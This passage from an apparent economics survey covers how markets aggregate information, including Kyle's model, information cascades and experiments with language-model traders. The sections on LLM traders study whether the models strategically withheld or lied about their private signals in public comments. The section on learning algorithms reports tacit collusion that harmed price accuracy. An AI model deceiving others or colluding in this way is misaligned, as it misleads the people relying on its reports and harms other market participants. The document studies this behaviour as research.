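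One example is a market on whether Britain will vote for Brexit in a referendum that might be cancelled. Trader 1 knows only whether it is cancelled, and trader 2 knows only whether the result is "no Brexit". The true state is Brexit, which the traders could work out by combining what they know. With a single prior that gives Brexit some chance, trader 1 moves the price above zero. Trader 2 learns from this that the referendum is going ahead and moves the price to 1. But if the traders have a range of priors, including one that gives Brexit no chance, and the market opens at 0, trader 1 repeats 0. Trader 2 learns nothing and also repeats 0, so the price stays at 0. If the market had opened at 1, the information would have come out. Whoever sets the opening price can therefore influence the final one, which Ostrovsky's theorem rules out for separable securities.

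The remedy is to trade a different security. If it pays 3 for Brexit, 2 for no Brexit and 1 for a cancelled referendum, the price doesn't get stuck, because trader 1 will name a price between 2 and 3 if the vote goes ahead and exactly 1 if it doesn't, however vague their beliefs. Galanis and colleagues call a security *strongly separable* if its price still comes to reflect all the traders' information when they are averse to ambiguity. Their laboratory markets supported the theory, but the designer has to know who knows what, because no security is strongly separable for every way of distributing the information.

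The paper's motivating example is a real market, run by the company Cultivate Labs, that closed at a 20% chance of Brexit when the polls were nearly level. That fits the theory, but one bad forecast about a close vote is weak evidence for any explanation.

*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026) studies a market in which traders can also pay for an extra signal before each move. The price settles only if all traders agree on it and none of them thinks another signal is worth buying.

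In one example, a security pays 0, 1, 2 or 3, and both traders expect 1.5 whatever they have seen. If trader 1 buys a noisy signal that the value is 0, the price drops to 1.2. Only trader 1's signal in the 0 state could have led to that price, so trader 2 can identify the state, move the price to 0 and profit from the signal without having paid for it.

If a security pays a different amount in every state and research is cheap enough, the market eventually aggregates all the traders' information, whoever they are and whatever they know at the start. As the cost of research falls, a poll of the traders improves gradually, but the market switches abruptly from sometimes getting stuck before it aggregates the information to always aggregating it.

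This guarantee generally doesn't hold for yes-or-no questions. Suppose each coin in the matching market is equally likely to land heads or tails, but the two are linked so that they match 99.9% of the time. Alice and Bob each put the probability of a match at 0.999, whatever they see. Certainty would be worth 79p on average at the usual stakes, so neither will pay a pound for more evidence. However low the cost, some prior puts the forecast close enough to 0 or 1 for this to happen. Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that the problem can arise whenever at least two states give a yes and at least two give a no, if the information is distributed unfavourably. In this example, though, the stuck price is far off in only one market in a thousand.

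### How much of it comes out in practice

In laboratory markets, prices reveal much less private information than the theorem predicts. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, pooled data from markets in which the experimenters knew exactly what each trader had been told (664 markets from five studies, according to Galanis). Prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. The estimate doesn't show why prices missed the rest. Traders may have withheld it, misread one another or run out of time.

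Some markets do much worse at revealing what traders know. Shachat and Srinivasan (2022), in *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, report experiments in which prices had no correlation with what the assets were worth. Prices instead settled around norms that the traders had developed among themselves.

Galanis ran the corresponding test on language models, using the market on sales and profit described earlier. The three models trade in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each gets one, two or three turns. The question has four versions:

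- **Easy:** the answer is yes if at least two figures are high. All three are.
- **Medium:** the answer is yes only if all three are high. C is low, and trader 3 knows it.
- **Hard:** the answer is yes only if all three are high, and they are.
- **Very Hard:** the answer is yes if exactly two are high. All three are, so the answer is no. Each trader sees the two figures for the *other* traders' countries.

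All four securities are separable. The theorem requires infinitely many rounds and the markets have at most nine, but three honest, well-reasoned moves are enough to reach the right answer in each version.

The Very Hard version adapts a well-known logic puzzle in which people must work out their own hat colour from others' failure to work out theirs. Trader 1 sees that B and C are high, but the answer depends on A, so trader 1 reports 0.5. Trader 2 sees that A and C are high and also reports 0.5. Trader 3 sees that A and B are high and needs to know whether C is high.

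Trader 3 can work out C from trader 2's decision to leave the price unchanged. If C had been low, trader 2 would have seen one high figure and one low one, and would have needed to know whether B was high or low. If B had been low as well, trader 1 would have seen two low figures and moved the price to 0. Trader 1 didn't do that, so trader 2 would have concluded that B was high and moved the price to 1. Since trader 2 left it at 0.5, C must be high, and trader 3 should move the price to 0.

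The main experiment, in January 2026, used eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small local models, gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. They formed twelve teams, eight of identical models and four mixed. Galanis varied the question, the number of rounds, the opening price, whether traders could post public comments, and whether the instructions were for myopic or strategic play. This gave 144 combinations and 1,772 markets, including a few accidental repeats. The prompt listed the price effects of various trades, so the models didn't have to calculate them.

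The median market gave the correct answer a probability of nearly 1 in the Easy and Medium versions, 0.73 in the Hard version and 0.5 in the Very Hard one. In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Below, a market is "right" if its final price is within 0.1 of the truth and "confidently wrong" if it is more than 0.9 away.

| Version | Right, Jan. | Right, April | Confidently wrong, Jan. | Confidently wrong, April | Near 0.5, Jan. | Near 0.5, April |
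|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Very Hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% | 37.6% | 66.0% |

Galanis concludes that the models, much like people, struggle once they need more than two levels of reasoning about one another. In an experiment by Kneeland that Galanis cites, 93% of participants were rational, but only 44% reasoned correctly about others' rationality to the third level, and 22% to the fourth. Galanis's markets had no human traders, so the comparison is between different tasks.

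Some of the failures happened simply because a trader didn't act on its own signal. In the Medium version, trader 3 can tell from its signal alone that the answer is no, and it always moves last. A confidently wrong final price there can't result from withholding or from misreading the other traders. The April models never made this mistake.

Some of the successes are also doubtful, because each version always used the same sales figures. The right answer in the Easy version was always yes, so a team that bought too eagerly would look well informed. In one market that Galanis prints in detail, trader 1 correctly put the probability at 0.75 but then bought enough shares to push the price to about 0.995, which it described as "still below my true belief", and the other two traders bought more. The price was right, but trader 1 had pushed it far above what its evidence supported. Galanis notes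 that the weaker teams' prices drifted towards 0.75 in both the Hard and Very Hard versions, although the two versions had opposite right answers.

Final prices in the Very Hard version may pile up near 0.5 because of either failed reasoning or caution. Trader 3's deduction works only if trader 2 would have made its own deduction had C been low. If the probability of that is *p*, trader 3 should set the forecast to (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*), which is 0 if *p* is 1, about 0.09 if *p* is 0.9, and 0.4 if *p* is one-third. So a trader that reasons well would still stay near 0.5 if it had little faith in its partner. We can't tell from the final prices alone which explanation is right. Better reasoning would fix a failure to make the deduction, but a cautious trader would also need grounds for trusting the others.

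### Talk, time and strategy

Public comments, longer markets and the instruction to think about future rounds made no detectable difference to accuracy. Theory predicts all three results, but only on the grounds that information should come out in every case, which plainly didn't happen. The lack of effect from comments is the most surprising, because in the Hard version two honest sentences from traders 1 and 2 would have given trader 3 the answer.

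These null results differ in strength. Galanis calculated that the experiment would probably have detected an effect of comments even if it were only 7% of the error's standard deviation. The experiment could rule out large average effects of the strategic prompt but not small ones. In the Hard version, it could not reliably have detected an effect on the median market even if the prompt had eliminated the error.

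Traders in a further 1,728 markets were given the findings from the earlier ones, including which factors affected profits and accuracy. Accuracy didn't improve, but they became less open in their comments.

### Did the models withhold on purpose?

At each turn, a model wrote a private explanation that only it would see later and, where the market allowed, a public comment. The private explanations averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40, and the private explanation was longer 94% of the time. Galanis calls this gap "information hoarding". The gap is a crude measure of hoarding because private reasoning is naturally longer than a public summary, and a few words are enough to reveal that sales in A were high.

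Gemini 3 Flash provided a more direct measure by reading every public comment and judging whether the trader had revealed its signal, withheld it or lied about it. In the market described above, all three opening comments mentioned a high probability of success but no sales figure, so they withheld the signal without lying. Traders were less open in the harder versions. But the statistical model puts the three categories on a single scale, so its results don't show how much of any change came from withholding and how much from lying.

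The strategic prompt, which told the models to consider later profits, had almost no effect on openness. If the models had been withholding signals to protect those profits, the prompt should have made them withhold more. Their comments may be vague simply because that is how they write about investments.

Openness did vary by round, rising in rounds 3, 6 and 9 and falling back in between. Galanis concludes that the models were matching a pattern, reacting to 3, 6 and 9 as the possible lengths of a market, rather than planning ahead. A trader that planned ahead might be more open on its last turn, since it has nothing to lose by revealing its signal once it has finished trading. But openness rose in round 6 even in nine-round markets, where the trader acting in that round would trade again, and traders 1 and 2 showed little or no extra openness on their own last turns.

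A problem with this, which Galanis partly acknowledges, is that rounds 3, 6 and 9 all belong to trader 3. Rearranging the estimates for nine-round markets by trader makes the pattern look quite different. The table shows how much lower the odds of a less open comment were than on trader 1's first turn.

| | First turn | Second turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | (baseline) | 11% lower | 17% lower |
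| Trader 2 | 32% lower | 15% lower | 6% lower |
| Trader 3 | 48% lower | 46% lower | 38% lower |

The peaks disappear. Trader 3 is more open than the others throughout, and if anything slightly less so at the end, although the differences between its own turns are small compared with the margin of error. Galanis says that the prompt included the possible market lengths, but the full prompt in the appendix, from a six-round market, includes only that market's length. A trader in a nine-round market would then have had no particular reason to think that round 3 or round 6 might be the last. A habit tied to trader 3's position explains the pattern at least as well. For instance, according to the prompt, trading returns to the first participant after "the last participant" has moved, which might make trader 3 write as if it were closing the discussion. Rotating the order of trading, or using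 four traders, would help separate the explanations.

Galanis argues that the case against planning holds either way, because it rests on what traders 1 and 2 did on their last turns. That evidence is also less decisive than it seems, because a trader who reveals a signal after their last trade loses nothing but gains nothing either, so a selfish planner has no reason to reveal it.

Trades are better evidence than comments because they affect profits. With independent sales figures and more than one turn each, traders 1 and 2 would often do better by waiting, as trader 1 did in the earlier example. But in the Easy and Medium versions, the more capable January teams' prices stayed close to the path that immediate, honest trading would produce. That supports Galanis's view that these models weren't planning ahead, so their failures in the harder versions probably had little to do with strategic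 delay.

This may not hold for later models. Galanis analysed comments only from the January markets, where most traders were small or inexpensive models, and three months later the stronger models had eliminated the errors in the Medium version. A model that can plan over several rounds might also learn that it benefits from waiting. Its early forecasts could then become less informative while its final ones stayed as accurate as before, and a test of final prices alone would not detect the change.

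## How informed traders release what they know slowly

In the markets described so far, everyone could see each trader's move, so an honest report revealed the trader's signal. Orders on a stock exchange are harder to interpret because they are usually anonymous and many come from people with no special knowledge of the company, such as someone selling shares to pay for a house. An informed trader can hide among these orders and profit from a signal without revealing all of it.

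Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much an informed trader should reveal and when. In his model, one trader knows exactly what an asset will be worth. *Noise traders* buy or sell random amounts unrelated to its value. Market makers fill everyone's orders, but they see only the total and can't tell who ordered what. Competition keeps their expected profit at zero, so the price they set is the asset's expected value given that total.

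### One auction

The asset's value *v* is normally distributed with mean *p*₀, the starting price, and standard deviation σv. The noise traders' combined order *u* is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σu. The informed trader sees *v* but not *u*, and orders *x* shares (a negative *x* is a sale).

Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ for each share of net buying:

*p* = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*)

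The number λ is the *price impact* of an order. Noise orders average zero, so the informed trader expects to pay *p*₀ + λ*x* per share and to make a profit of

(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)*x*

This is largest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/(2λ). The trader therefore orders β shares for every pound by which the price is wrong, where β = 1/(2λ) is the trading intensity.

The market makers' price must also be right on average, given how the informed trader behaves. Their best estimate of *v* is a straight line in the total order, with slope

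λ = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²)

Replacing λ with 1/(2β) gives β²σv² = σu², so

β = σu/σv and λ = σv/(2σu)

If σv = £10 and σu = 1,000 shares, the trader orders 100 shares per pound of mispricing, and each share moves the price by half a penny. If the price starts at £50 and the asset is worth £60, the trader buys 1,000 shares at an expected price of £55 each, for an expected profit of £5,000. Buying 1,500 shares would push the expected price to £57.50 and cut the expected profit to £3,750. Buying 2,000 would push the expected price to £60 and reduce the expected profit to zero.

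At this intensity, informed orders vary as much as noise orders, so each accounts for half the variance of total orders. The auction halves the variance of *v*, from 100 to 50. More noise trading would not make the price less informative, because the informed trader would increase its orders in proportion. If noise trading doubled, the informed trader's orders and profit would also double, at the noise traders' expense.

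Kyle proved that this is the only equilibrium in which orders and prices are linear, and *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) rules out all others. The assumption of normal distributions matters, though. In *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games*, Kühn and Lorenz (2023) allow any distribution with finitely many values and find that the informed trader must in general randomise its orders.

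### A second auction, and then many

Suppose there is a second auction, with a new batch of noise orders of the same size, before anyone else learns *v*. The trader has no reason to hold back in this auction because it is the last, so half of the remaining uncertainty disappears. But in the first auction, every share the trader buys narrows the gap between the price and *v* that it can exploit in the second.

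Suppose the market makers expected the trader to treat the first auction as if it were the only one, and the asset was worth £10 more than its price. Cutting the first order from 1,000 shares to 900 would cost the trader just £50 in that auction, because orders close to the best size are almost as profitable. The price would be 50p lower on average going into the second auction, where the trader would expect to make about £370 more.

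So the trader holds back, and market makers take this into account. Let *k* be the price impact in the first auction divided by the price impact in the second. On average, the trader's best first order closes a fraction (2 − *k*)/(4 − *k*) of the gap between price and value, which is also the share of the uncertainty that the auction removes. For the market makers' prices to be right on average, this share must equal *k*²/4. This gives a *k* of about 1.11, so the first auction removes about 31% of the uncertainty, down from 50%. In the example, the trader buys about 667 shares in the first auction. Together, the auctions remove about 65% of the uncertainty, compared with 75% if the trader had held nothing back for the second.

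Kyle then divided a trading day with a fixed amount of noise trading into more and more auctions. In the limit, trading is continuous and the trader's information enters the price at a constant rate. After a fraction *t* of the day, the remaining variance is (1 − *t*)σv², so half the uncertainty is gone by midday and all of it by the close. If σu is 1,000 shares for the whole day, the trader expects to make £10,000, twice the profit from a single auction.

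The rate is constant because the price impact has to be. If orders moved the price less in the afternoon, the trader could cheaply push the price the wrong way in the morning, then trade heavily against that distortion for unlimited profit. If orders moved the price more in the afternoon, the trader would use up all its information beforehand. With a constant price impact, all gradual schedules that bring the price to *v* by the close are equally profitable, but only the steady one keeps the market makers' prices right on average.

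Alice, predicting whether two coins were both heads, did best by staying silent until her last turn. Kyle's trader does not wait, because each batch of noise orders can hide its trades only once. *The Privacy Subsidy* (2026) cites a version of the model by Huddart, Hughes and Levine in which the informed trader loses this cover because it must disclose its trades afterwards. Prices then reflect the information faster, and the trader earns less.

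### When several traders are informed

A lone informed trader can take its time because nobody else will use the information first. Suppose a second trader also knows *v*. Each now ignores the fact that its own buying makes the asset more expensive for the other. In a single auction with the asset worth £10 more than its price, each buys about 707 shares, and their combined expected profit is £4,714, less than the £5,000 one trader would have made alone. Solving the two-auction model again for two traders shows how much less they hold back:

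| Uncertainty removed | One informed trader | Two with the same information |
|---|---|---|
| By a single auction | 50% | 67% |
| By the first of two auctions | 31% | 56% |
| By both auctions together | 65% | 85% |

Holden and Subrahmanyam showed in 1992 that traders with identical information race to trade on it as auctions become more frequent. In the limit, they reveal almost all of it almost immediately.

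In Foster and Viswanathan's 1996 model, each trader has a different, imperfect signal. The traders still race at first to use the information their signals have in common, but late in the day they may wait for each other to trade. *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders* (2026) proves that this model has an equilibrium for any number of auctions.

Suppose the asset's value is the sum of two figures, A and B. The market makers have learned from earlier trading that the sum is about 20, but not how it splits. One trader sees that A is 14, where the market makers would have guessed 10, and thinks the asset is slightly underpriced. The other trader has probably seen a low B and thinks it is slightly overpriced. Each would now like the other to trade first, because the rival's order would move the price in the waiting trader's favor.

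Back, Cao and Willard solved the continuous-time version in *Imperfect competition among informed traders* (2000). After some point in the day, the price reflects less of the traders' pooled information than it would if a single trader held all of it. So whether adding informed traders speeds up information aggregation depends on how much their signals overlap and when one looks at the price.

### Rushing on weak research

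In these models, traders have their information from the start. *The Time Cost of Information in Financial Markets* (Kendall, 2016) instead lets traders choose how long to spend on research. A trader can read a company's accounts and trade now on a weak signal, or study the whole industry and trade later on a better one. While the trader waits, news or a rival's trade may move the price closer to the asset's true value, leaving less profit.

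Suppose a share will be worth either £100 or nothing. The quick signal is right 70% of the time and the slow one 73%. If *p* is the current probability that the share is valuable and *q* is the signal's accuracy, a trader expects to make £100 × 2*p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1) per share, ignoring the dealer's margin. In the last column below, public news that is right 70% of the time comes out while the trader is doing the slower research.

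| Starting probability | Trade now | Wait, no news | Wait, news comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £20.00 | £23.00 | £19.32 |
| 90% | £7.20 | £8.28 | £7.75 |

Without news, the slower research adds £3.00 when the starting probability is 50% and only £1.08 when it is 90%. A trader who paid money for research would therefore buy more when the outcome was more uncertain. But news also moves the price most when uncertainty is high, so a trader whose research takes time rather than money should rush at 50% and wait at 90%. Kendall proves the general result for markets in which informed traders are sufficiently rare, with a rival's trade taking the place of the news. As a result, traders do the least research when it would improve the price most.

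Kendall also reports that a laboratory test of a closely related model supports the mechanism. The protein scientists in Hill and Stein's study faced a similar choice. A batch auction, which executes orders together at set intervals, would remove the advantage of trading a moment earlier, but not the advantage of skipping a week of research to trade sooner.

### Learning algorithms that trade too little

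Kyle's trader calculates how much to hold back. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied what happens when algorithms have to learn this by trial and error. In the basic set-up, two algorithms trade in a version of Kyle's market, with a new asset every period. Both know the asset's value, so if they compete, they should trade more in total than a lone informed trader would. A cartel would limit its total orders to what a lone trader would choose and share the profit.

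Each algorithm uses *Q-learning*. It keeps a table of the estimated profit from each possible order in each situation, which is defined by the previous price, the previous value and the current value. After every trade, it updates the entry for that order and situation using the profit it made and its estimate of future profit. It usually picks the order with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random, less often over time.

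The algorithms settled on smaller orders and earned higher profits than they would have under competition. They did this without communicating or being told to cooperate. As a result, prices were less informative and further from the assets' true values.

Dou and colleagues identify two causes. The first, which they call "artificial intelligence", appears when there is little noise trading and many other investors trade against price movements without looking at news. The previous price then shows fairly clearly whether anyone traded aggressively. The algorithms learn to trade gently after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one, so an algorithm that trades aggressively while the others trade gently soon faces tougher competition from them.

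They call the second cause "artificial stupidity". Suppose an algorithm places a large buy order when noise traders happen to be buying too. The price overshoots, the algorithm loses heavily, and it lowers its estimate of what large orders earn. It then rarely tries one again, so the estimate stays too low. If the noise traders had been selling, the order would have made an unusually high profit and raised the estimate, but the algorithm would have kept placing large orders until the estimate came back down. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect, and the algorithm gradually stops placing large orders because they are the most exposed to luck.

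Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the paper by Dou and colleagues says there was none. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than they would under competition when each could gain in the short run by trading harder at the others' expense. They acknowledge that the second mechanism might not count as collusion under the definition used in earlier work on pricing algorithms. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because breaking up a cartel would not correct an algorithm that has learned the wrong lesson from bad luck.

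Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. In a noisy market, the rival of a Q-learner that deviated this way did not react, and the deviation was profitable. Even a Q-learner with no rival traded too little, which supports the bad-luck explanation. With little noise, rivals did respond on average, but the deviation still earned a small profit. This supports the punishment mechanism less strongly than Dou and colleagues' account would suggest.

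Real markets might not produce the same behaviour. Dou and colleagues' simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, although they note that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them in real ones. The results may also depend on the type of algorithm. In *ABIDES-MARL* (2025), learning agents reproduced Kyle's gradual release of information when they could use only linear trading rules. With a more flexible neural network, the informed trader pushed prices to the bottom of the permitted range, whatever the starting price. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, finds that few studies have observed such agents trading together in a live market.

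### Language models in Kyle's market

Tran and Yu also put language models in a repeated Kyle market. Two traders learn the asset's value each period and are prompted to maximise total profit, with no mention of competition or collusion. Noise trading helps hide their orders, so when it quadruples, their orders should too.

Models that did not reason before answering barely adjusted their orders to the amount of noise trading. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each ordered 0.80 shares per unit of value when there was little noise trading and 0.93 when there was four times as much. The competitive amounts are 0.35 and 1.41. Their orders were therefore large enough to look like reckless competition in the first market and small enough to look like collusion in the second.

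None of the models punished a rival for trading harder unless their instructions told them to. In 140 tests on uninstructed traders, the response to harder trading was statistically significant only twice, about what chance would produce. Models instructed to punish did respond when they could see each other's orders, so the method can detect punishment. The most recent model in the study, GPT-5.5 from April 2026, traded almost exactly as competitive theory predicts, whether noise trading was heavy or light.

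*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes another simulation, in which language models traded alongside noise traders and a market maker. Prices tracked the asset's value much more closely as the models' share of the market grew. The differences between model families came from how strongly their orders responded to the gap between price and value.

Every period in Tran and Yu's market brings a new asset, so the market tests how much an informed trader reveals but not how the trader spreads its orders over time. Kyle's two-auction model would test both. In the earlier example, a trader that plans ahead should buy about 667 shares in the first auction, while a myopic trader facing the same price impact would buy about 1,080.

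## When agents follow others against their own evidence

Kyle's trader withholds information on purpose. A group can also lose information when all its members act promptly and in good faith, if they see each other's actions but not the evidence behind them. Two papers from 1992 explain how: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In an *information cascade*, each agent rationally ignores its own signal and follows its predecessors.

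### How two farmers can decide for a thousand

Suppose farmers choose one at a time between a new seed and an old one. The new seed is equally likely to be better or worse. Each farmer has run a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the trials' errors are independent. Each farmer sees what earlier farmers planted but not their trial results. A farmer whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own trial.

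1. The first farmer has no other evidence and follows the trial, so everyone can infer its result.
2. The second farmer plants the same seed if the second trial agrees with the first. If it disagrees, the two trials cancel out and the farmer goes by their own. Either way, everyone can infer the result.
3. Suppose both planted the new seed. Two favourable trials make the probability that it is better 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. If the third farmer's own trial was unfavourable, it cancels one of the others and the probability falls to 70%. The third farmer therefore plants the new seed whatever the trial showed.
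4. The fourth farmer knows this and learns nothing from the third farmer's choice. That leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, and every later farmer too.

If the first two farmers disagree, their trials cancel out and the third starts afresh. Each new pair is right together 49% of the time, wrong together 9% of the time and split 42% of the time. The first pair to agree sets off the cascade, so the probability of a wrong one is

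0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

More farmers don't improve on this, because on average only about 3.4 trials ever become public. A secret vote among the same farmers would keep getting better:

| Number of farmers | Last in line chooses wrongly | Majority in a secret vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 25 | 15.5% | 1.7% |
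| 101 | 15.5% | about 0.001% |

So a thousand farmers in a line do about as well as five who vote without seeing each other's choices, which is why independent first reports are an obvious cure. Yet nobody in the line is being foolish. A farmer in the cascade whose own trial was unfavourable is right 70% of the time by following the others and only 30% of the time by following the trial. Going by the trial would help everyone further down the line, but the farmer would bear the cost. (The model also fixes the order of moves. Farmers who could choose when to plant would have a reason to let others go first.)

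### What breaks a cascade

The thousandth farmer may see 999 fields of the new seed, but in the evidence behind them, favourable trials outnumber unfavourable ones by only two. A little public news can therefore end the copying. If a college publishes one unfavourable trial, no more accurate than the farmers' own, the lead falls to one. The next farmer whose own trial is unfavourable then has evenly balanced evidence and follows that trial.

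In the version of the cascade model in Romano's (2009) *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, even weak news can stop an investor from following others. Each investor has a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time, and undecided investors toss a coin. After two investments, a third investor with a bad signal still invests but puts the chance of success at only 5/9, because the second investor may have tossed a coin. Contrary news that is right more than about 56% of the time would change the third investor's mind. Romano also notes that a cascade would never develop if investors could see each other's signals from the start.

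Finer actions also help. Suppose the farmers announce probabilities instead of choosing a seed. After two favourable trials, the third farmer says 93% if the next trial is favourable and 70% if it is not, and everyone can tell which. That is why honest traders would not fall into this cascade under Hanson's market scoring rule. (The price on two matching coins stuck for a different reason: neither trader's signal changed their forecast at all.)

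Even coarse choices can carry more information if agents make them repeatedly. In one treatment of an experiment with signals that were 60% accurate, subjects saw each other's guesses about the colour of an urn but not the balls they had drawn. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) points out that they could have revealed their signals by basing their guesses on them in every round but the last. In a scoring-rule market, Alice had a reason to hide what she knew because she could move a second time. The subjects in this experiment were not competing to improve one shared forecast, so they would not have lost profit to a rival by revealing their signals.

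A cascade also requires the public evidence to outweigh the strongest signal that any agent might have. Romano credits Smith and Sørensen with showing that if signals can be arbitrarily strong, some agent will eventually have one strong enough to act against the majority, and public belief converges to the truth. Agents may still act alike for a long time, but this is a herd rather than a cascade, because some of them would have acted differently on a different signal. Chamley showed that convergence is exponentially slower than it would be if everyone could see the signals.

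In the farmers' example, the cost of adopting the new seed never changes. Suppose the farmers instead trade a share that pays £1 if the new seed is better, and a dealer sets its price at the probability implied by earlier trades. After two purchases, the price is 84.5p. A trader with a favourable trial values the share at 92.7p and buys, while one with an unfavourable trial values it at 70p and sells. Each trade therefore reveals the trader's signal, so no cascade starts. In Glosten and Milgrom's 1985 model, a dealer facing better-informed traders also sets prices using what earlier trades imply, but charges buyers a little more than it pays sellers.

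Avery and Zemsky showed in 1998 that herding can return if the dealer is less sure than the traders are that anyone has information. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, give an example with an asset that is first priced at 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Informed traders know that each earlier order had a 95% chance of coming from another informed trader, but the dealer puts that chance at 14% and so adjusts the price too little. After four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade, the price is only 62. A trader with an unfavourable signal should still value the asset at 83 and therefore buy.

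### Following others to look competent

Forecasters may follow others even when they learn nothing from them. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who want to appear skilled but don't know whether they are. Skilled managers tend to receive the same signal, while unskilled ones receive unrelated noise, so contradicting an earlier manager suggests that at least one of the two is unskilled. If a manager copies the earlier one and both are wrong, they share the blame, and observers may attribute the mistake to bad luck.

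Reputation can distort forecasts even when there is nobody to copy. Suppose everyone thinks a company's profit has an 80% chance of rising. A forecaster is equally likely to be skilled, with a signal that is right 90% of the time, or unskilled, with a signal that is right half the time, and doesn't know which. An honest forecaster would put the chance of a rise at 63% if the signal points to a fall and 90% if it points to a rise. Clients infer the signal from the forecast and later check it against the profit. They then put the chance that the forecaster is skilled at 64% if the signal was right and 17% if it was wrong. A forecaster whose signal points to a fall therefore has a reason to forecast 90% anyway, because profit is still more likely to rise than fall.

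A forecaster with a bad signal who honestly gives a 63% chance that profit will rise reveals that signal, and will probably look wrong because profit is still more likely to rise than fall. The clients' rating of the forecaster will average 34%. Saying 90% instead raises the average to 47%, so the forecaster hides the bad signal.

*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that forecasters shade their reports towards the consensus if the market takes those reports at face value. If the market understands their incentive to do this, the forecasts in equilibrium are imprecise but not biased towards the consensus.

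Asking for probabilities or for the underlying evidence can stop a cascade but still leave reputational herding in place. A farmer in a cascade has no reason to lie about the trial if asked, whereas the forecaster has a reason to misreport what he knows.

The wish to look good can also push forecasters away from the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts differ too much in a winner-takes-all contest. Suppose ten forecasters are predicting whether a company's profit will rise or fall, and those who are right split a prize. Nine have predicted a rise, which the tenth thinks is 80% likely. Agreeing would give the tenth an 80% chance of winning a tenth of the prize, or 8% of it on average. Predicting a fall would give them a 20% chance of winning the whole prize, or 20% of it on average. Forecasters who already know they are skilled may also want to stand out, since copying others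 would hide their ability. Lamont's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) found that economists made more radical, and generally less accurate, forecasts as they became older and more established.

### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Students guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each heard the earlier guesses and privately saw one drawn ball, which pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. *Information Choice in a Social Learning Experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2018) calls this the standard design. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds where the draws made them possible.

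Later work found that people follow others less than they should. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) combined data from 13 such experiments. When the evidence favoured following others against their own signal, players earned 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than random guessing would have earned. The average player abandoned their own signal only when the odds against it were greater than 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. In Anderson and Holt's design, a cascade should begin when a player has heard two matching guesses and drawn the opposite ball. If the earlier players reasoned correctly, the odds against that player's own signal are exactly 2 to 1, so the average player would be undecided about whether to follow.

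This stubbornness costs the individual money but gives later players new evidence. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran longer sequences, of 20 and 40 players, for *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007). Cascades kept collapsing and forming again, and when they changed direction, they went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. The 15.5% in the farmers' example applies to perfectly rational agents, and real people may escape wrong cascades in which those agents would stay.

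People may also form cascades where theory rules them out. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck told subjects how many predecessors had invested, but not how many had declined or where the subjects themselves stood in line. A small number of investments could mean only that few people had gone before. Theory predicts no cascades of refusal in this setting, but they occurred.

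Moving prices discourage herding among professionals, as the theory predicts. In a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, which Hansen and Lee use as their benchmark, 32 finance professionals stated in each round what they would do for each of two possible signals. When the dealer knew that everyone was informed, the professionals chose the same trade for both signals in 19% of decisions. That trade followed the crowd in only about 5% of all decisions and went against it in about 9%. When the dealer was unsure whether everyone was informed, following the crowd was the best choice in 39.5% of decisions, but the professionals did so in only about 4%.

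### Thirteen models and 48 songs

The largest test of herding in language models covered in this report is about taste. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Music Lab, an online experiment published by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in 2006 in which people could download songs by unknown bands. The researchers put participants into parallel "worlds", some of which showed how many times each song had already been downloaded. Different songs became hits in different worlds.

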